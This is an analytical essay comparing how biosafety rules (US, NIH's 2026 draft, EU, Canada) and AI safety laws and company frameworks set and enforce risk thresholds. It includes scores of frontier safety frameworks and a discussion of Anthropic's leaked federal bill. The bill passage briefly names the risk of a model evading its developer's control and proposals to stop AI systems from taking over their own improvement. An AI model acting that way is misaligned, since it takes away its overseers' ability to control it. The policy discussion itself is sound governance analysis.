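The US biosafety manual has the least force, although American laboratories take their four levels from it. Lingenfelter (2026) points out in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that the manual describes itself as advisory, not regulatory. Nobody inspects laboratories for compliance with the manual as such or fines them for ignoring it. It becomes binding only when another rule adopts it.

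NIH's guidelines for genetic research are stronger, because NIH (2026) describes them as a term and condition of its awards, so an institution that breaks them can lose funding. They cover only recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they don't apply to a university that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria but may apply to one that adds a glowing marker gene to a much less dangerous microbe.

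European rules bind employers regardless of who funds the work. *Council Directive 93/88/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1993) contained the first European list of microbes in Groups 2 to 4 and gave most member states until April 30, 1994, to put the directive into national law. National labor inspectors enforce the resulting laws, and each country sets its own penalties.

The list was binding but allowed some exceptions. Asterisks marked some Group 3 microbes that do not normally infect people through the air, such as rabies virus and the typhoid bacterium. For these, governments could let laboratories drop some Group 3 measures after assessing the work. The directive was also stricter than the early American list about unlisted microbes. Leaving a microbe off the list did not place it in Group 1, and a virus already isolated from people but not yet assessed had to be at least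 Group 2 unless a government had proof that it was unlikely to cause disease.

Most Canadian facilities working with human or animal pathogens in Risk Groups 2 to 4 must get a licence, an import permit or both in advance, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk Groups*. Classifications from other countries have no regulatory significance in Canada, so a laboratory there can't cite NIH's Group 2 listing for anthrax to justify weaker precautions.

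The United States has a comparable law only for its list of select agents, the microbes and toxins that the government considers most at risk of misuse. Anyone who holds one must register, no matter who funds the research.

| Rule | Legal force | Who checks | Penalty | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biosafety manual | Advice | Nobody, for the manual itself | None of its own | Everyone, unless another rule adopts it |
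| NIH guidelines | Condition of NIH funding | Mainly the institution's own biosafety committee, which reports to NIH | Extra conditions on grants, or loss of them | Most institutions without NIH money, and work with unmodified microbes |
| EU directives | Binding on employers through national law | National labor inspectors | Set by each country | People who are not at work, such as hobbyists |
| Canada's pathogen law | Licence needed for Groups 2 to 4 | Federal inspectors | Fines, prison or loss of the licence | Group 1 work and exempt activities |
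| US select agent rules | Registration required by law | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | Civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, before inflation adjustments; prison for unregistered possession | Work with unlisted microbes |

The biggest gap is for privately funded American laboratories. A company with no federal money could grow tuberculosis bacteria, which are in Risk Group 3 but not on the select agent list, without following the manual or seeking a biosafety committee's approval. General workplace safety law would still apply, but no biosafety agency would have to approve the work. There is a similar gap for companies that make DNA to order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has designed a workable screening system for federally funded science and that Congress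 needs to extend it to everyone else.

### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on August 19, contains a draft policy that would replace the genetic research guidelines after nearly 50 years. It would cover all biomedical laboratory research that could endanger human health and involves any of these:

- unmodified microbes that cause disease in people
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, except plants
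- toxins, and prions, which are misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease
- cells or organisms that contain any of the above

The policy would therefore cover the tuberculosis culture at any institution with NIH funding, even if someone else paid for that project. CITI Program, a research training provider, advises institutions to consider the effect on all their research, not only the laboratories that NIH supports. The policy would still not cover a company with no NIH money, but NIH encourages such companies to comply voluntarily and asked for ideas on how to persuade them.

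The draft sorts research by who must approve it before it starts.

| Approval needed from | Type of research |
|---|---|
| NIH and the local biosafety committee | New, emerging or animal-borne agents with no assigned risk group or recommended containment level; first requests to lower containment for Group 3 or 4 agents, or to go below BSL-2 with gene drive organisms (engineered so that a chosen gene spreads through a population) |
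| The full local committee | Unmodified Group 3 and 4 agents; most genetically modified ones; prions; toxins on the select agent list |
| One committee member or a small group | Unmodified Group 2 agents; modified Group 1 agents; well-understood cell lines; other toxins |
| Nobody, under this policy | Unmodified Group 1 agents |

The 1969 classification put unstudied microbes in the lowest class by default, whereas the draft would have NIH decide how to contain them before anyone began work. The draft's definition of a "novel" agent includes organisms designed with the help of AI. For an organism assembled from several sources, investigators would have to consider the highest risk group among those sources and assume at first that every piece of genetic material keeps its original function.

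The draft would loosen the rule on lowering containment. NIH says local committees currently need its approval before lowering the level for any project. The draft would keep that requirement only for first requests, and only if they involve Group 3 or 4 agents or would take gene drive organisms below BSL-2. NIH would publish its decisions, and local committees could then approve work that NIH had already allowed at the lower level. Committees could lower containment for Group 2 agents on their own. This would free NIH's specialists for the most dangerous work, but a mistaken first approval could lead many laboratories to use too little containment.

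Institutions would also have to give NIH a written assurance that they will comply, naming who is responsible for biosafety and linking to their procedures. They could not start covered research until NIH approved the assurance, which would last up to four years. Each local committee would need at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. Members could not vote on their own projects. Committees could approve a project for at most three years, and their minutes would have to stay on a public website for at least five years.

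These duties would make concealment harder, but the institution would still do the day-to-day checking. A laboratory working at BSL-3 or BSL-4 would need a biological safety officer to inspect it, normally one employed by the institution. A university that depends on NIH grants would face a serious threat if NIH found a violation, because NIH could add conditions to a grant, end it or consider the violation in future funding decisions.

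The draft leaves open whether risk groups are still useful as the starting point for an assessment, especially for genetically modified agents. NIH asked whether laboratories should rely on the manual's biosafety levels instead. An assessor could start from the minimum levels the manual recommends for many known agents, even though a biosafety level is normally the result of a risk assessment. Dropping risk groups would mean rewriting most of the approval tiers, since the draft assigns projects to NIH, the full committee or a single member by risk group.

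None of this is in force. The October 16 *Academy Update* (2026), The Academy's briefing for radiology researchers, still listed the October 19 deadline for comments, and NIH had not published a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so laboratories will follow the old guidelines until well into 2027.

### Reporting accidents

The draft policy would also change what outsiders can learn about accidents. Currently, institutions must report significant problems to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. The public can see the reports by filing a freedom of information request.

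Under the draft, an institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours, or as soon as it became aware, of any of the following:

- a confirmed or possible laboratory infection
- a release that could endanger the community
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including an equipment failure that a backup system covered
- an exposure at BSL-2 that needed treatment specific to the microbe
- a violation of the rules, such as working without committee approval

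A full report would follow within 30 days. Institutions would report less serious incidents, such as most animal bites at BSL-2, only to the local committee. In both cases, the institution would have to post the final report online, and NIH would publish a yearly summary.

Public reporting can discourage honesty, because a laboratory that reports every minor failure may look more dangerous than one that hides such failures. The draft therefore includes a second, confidential channel, run by a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. Institutions could voluntarily report near misses to the center, which would remove identifying details. NIH would promise not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions, unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

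The new data would still be hard to interpret without a count of the people doing each kind of work. If one institution has 12 incidents a year among 300 laboratory workers and another has 4 among 50, the first has three times as many incidents but half the rate (4% against 8%). Surveys of laboratory infections have lacked these counts since the 1950s, and NIH could now ask for them.

AI companies also need both mandatory and confidential reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A confidential system would be more useful for failures that hurt nobody, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' traffic. Other developers could have checked their filters for the same fault as soon as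 they heard about it, without knowing which company had made the mistake.

### Laws and commitments on AI thresholds

AI rules similarly range from advice to law, but even the binding ones mostly leave companies to define dangerous capabilities themselves.

| Rule | Legal force | Threshold | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks | Voluntary, unless a law refers to them | Each company writes its own | Mainly bad publicity |
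| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Each company promises to write its own | None |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Compute and revenue decide who is covered; companies write the capability thresholds | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Similar | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Binding | 10^25 training operations trigger stricter duties; no fixed capability threshold | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
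| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories define their own risk tiers | The company has to show compliance in some other way |

The Seoul commitments show how little an unenforced promise can achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had committed to publish a framework but had not done so. xAI, the developer of Grok, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds.

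California's SB 53 goes further by making a company's own framework enforceable. A company that promises to test every new model for biological risk and then skips the test can be fined, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Like the RAISE Act, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and economic damage. This definition determines which risks a company's framework must cover, but not the level of capability at which the company must act.

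This approach can reward vague writing. A company can avoid making a promise that a court could enforce by writing "we may pause" instead of "we will pause". Some frameworks had already become vaguer before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the law did not cause those changes. In 2025 xAI replaced several uses of "would" with "may", including in a passage about notifying the police. Google DeepMind's framework had defined one AI research threshold with the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, but the next edition referred only to "historical rates".

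SB 53 partly addresses this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so a company can't weaken a promise without disclosing it. Signatories to the EU code must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can request information and evaluate models. A regulator that compares several frameworks may notice vague wording that a court considering a single case would miss.

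### How much the frameworks promise

If a law enforces a company's own framework, its strength depends on what the framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025 and later revised, assessed the twelve frameworks then available. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped them under four equally weighted headings, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments and two others checked them for consistency.

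| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

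The last row describes an imaginary company that copied whichever company did best on each criterion. Suppose there were two criteria, and one company scored 80% and 20% while another scored 10% and 60%. Their averages would be 50% and 35%, but a company that copied the better answer each time would average 70%. On the real criteria, the imaginary company scores 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise much more without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where older industries have practices to copy, such as internal audits and risk committees.

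The companies' weakest answers are the most relevant to enforcement. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None expressed acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. An inspector with full access to one of these companies could find out what it had done, but would often have no stated number to compare it with.

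The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. A company could also score well for defining a threshold that was far too high. The criteria came from earlier work by SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, before the February 2026 rewrite removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check their judgments.

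### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the state laws, it would give the federal government a route to stopping a release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how the process would work:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them if this does not affect their independence.
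2. An evaluator that finds a catastrophic risk reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department takes its evidence to a federal court in Washington, D.C.
4. A judge decides whether to stop the release.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's control.

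This limit applies to harm rather than capability, and it has no stated probability. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of contributing to an attack next month that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people within five years. The expected deaths are 36 and 1,000, but a judge might find only the first risk imminent. The bill would be easier to apply if it specified how likely the harm had to be and over what period.

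Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects mainly to the bill's procedure. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order could do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of allowing the release. The bill would also override state laws such as SB 53 and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

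There is a reasonable case for involving a court. An administration could use the power to block models to punish a company it disliked, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill partly out of that fear. Requiring the government to show evidence to a judge would help protect against this. But courts can move slowly, and an order comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights. A short automatic delay on the model's release while the judge considers the case could address both concerns.

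The main competing proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would also require outside evaluators and override most state laws on frontier AI, but it includes standards and licensing for the evaluators. Hashim considers it much stronger overall, but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

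*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 20 that Anthropic had said it would revise its draft. In November, Amodei proposed broader principles, which added embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and measures to pace the whole industry. Other proposals in Washington differ more widely. TechSpot mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence and imprison developers for up to 20 years, and a pact from President Trump that is only "morally binding".

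### Should capability thresholds be binding?

Comparability is a good reason to put thresholds into law. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum so that careful companies face less pressure to match weaker ones, but a company can ignore a voluntary minimum. A legal minimum would let outside auditors apply the same test to every company. It would also answer Anthropic's objection to being the only company that follows its industry-wide recommendations.

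Deterrence is another reason, though it depends on the size of the penalty. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

p × F > G

A fine deters a company when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught and fined exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a safety test would delay a release by 30 days and each day is worth $5 million, so skipping the test gains the company $150 million. If the chance of a fine is 50%, California's maximum for one violation has an expected cost of only $500,000. The fine would have to exceed $300 million to deter the company. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would exceed that amount for a company with annual revenue above $10 billion. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation add to these costs but are harder to predict.

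Canada's licences and NIH's proposed assurances instead require an institution to get approval before it starts work. A company that cannot release a model without a licence has less to gain from calculating whether a fine is worth risking. But the regulator needs enough staff to decide quickly, or it will delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

The most serious objection to binding thresholds is that they are hard to change. NIH's first rules for recombinant DNA were much stricter than the evidence justified, and the agency relaxed most of them within four years. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had put the containment levels into law, changing them would have required another act of Congress. AI thresholds will probably need revision more often. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold twice in 2026, and some of those changes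 corrected mistakes.

The evidence for setting a legal threshold is also thin. Courts need a test they can rely on, and Anterola and colleagues could not justify any numerical limit for biological misuse. A number in a statute might look more certain than the research behind it. If it were too high, companies could cite it as proof that a dangerous model was acceptable. A law without numbers could be too vague, a complaint Reardon reports about the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research.

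European and Canadian biosafety law suggest a way to reduce the rigidity. Both legally require containment of dangerous microbes but keep the list of microbes where it is easier to change than the requirement itself. The EU put its list in an annex that it promised to update as knowledge changed, and Canada keeps its classifications in an online database. An AI law could likewise require every large developer to test its models, report the results and apply stronger safeguards above a threshold, while an agency set the threshold and revised it on a published schedule. Hashim reports that Anthropic's leaked draft never allows the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, which would rule out this approach.

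The agency could start without a numerical threshold in some areas. For cyber attack, it could set a provisional limit and adjust it as better evidence arrived. For biology, it could begin by requiring every developer to run the same tests and send the results to the agency before release. Developers would then have to produce the evidence that is still missing for a defensible biological threshold.
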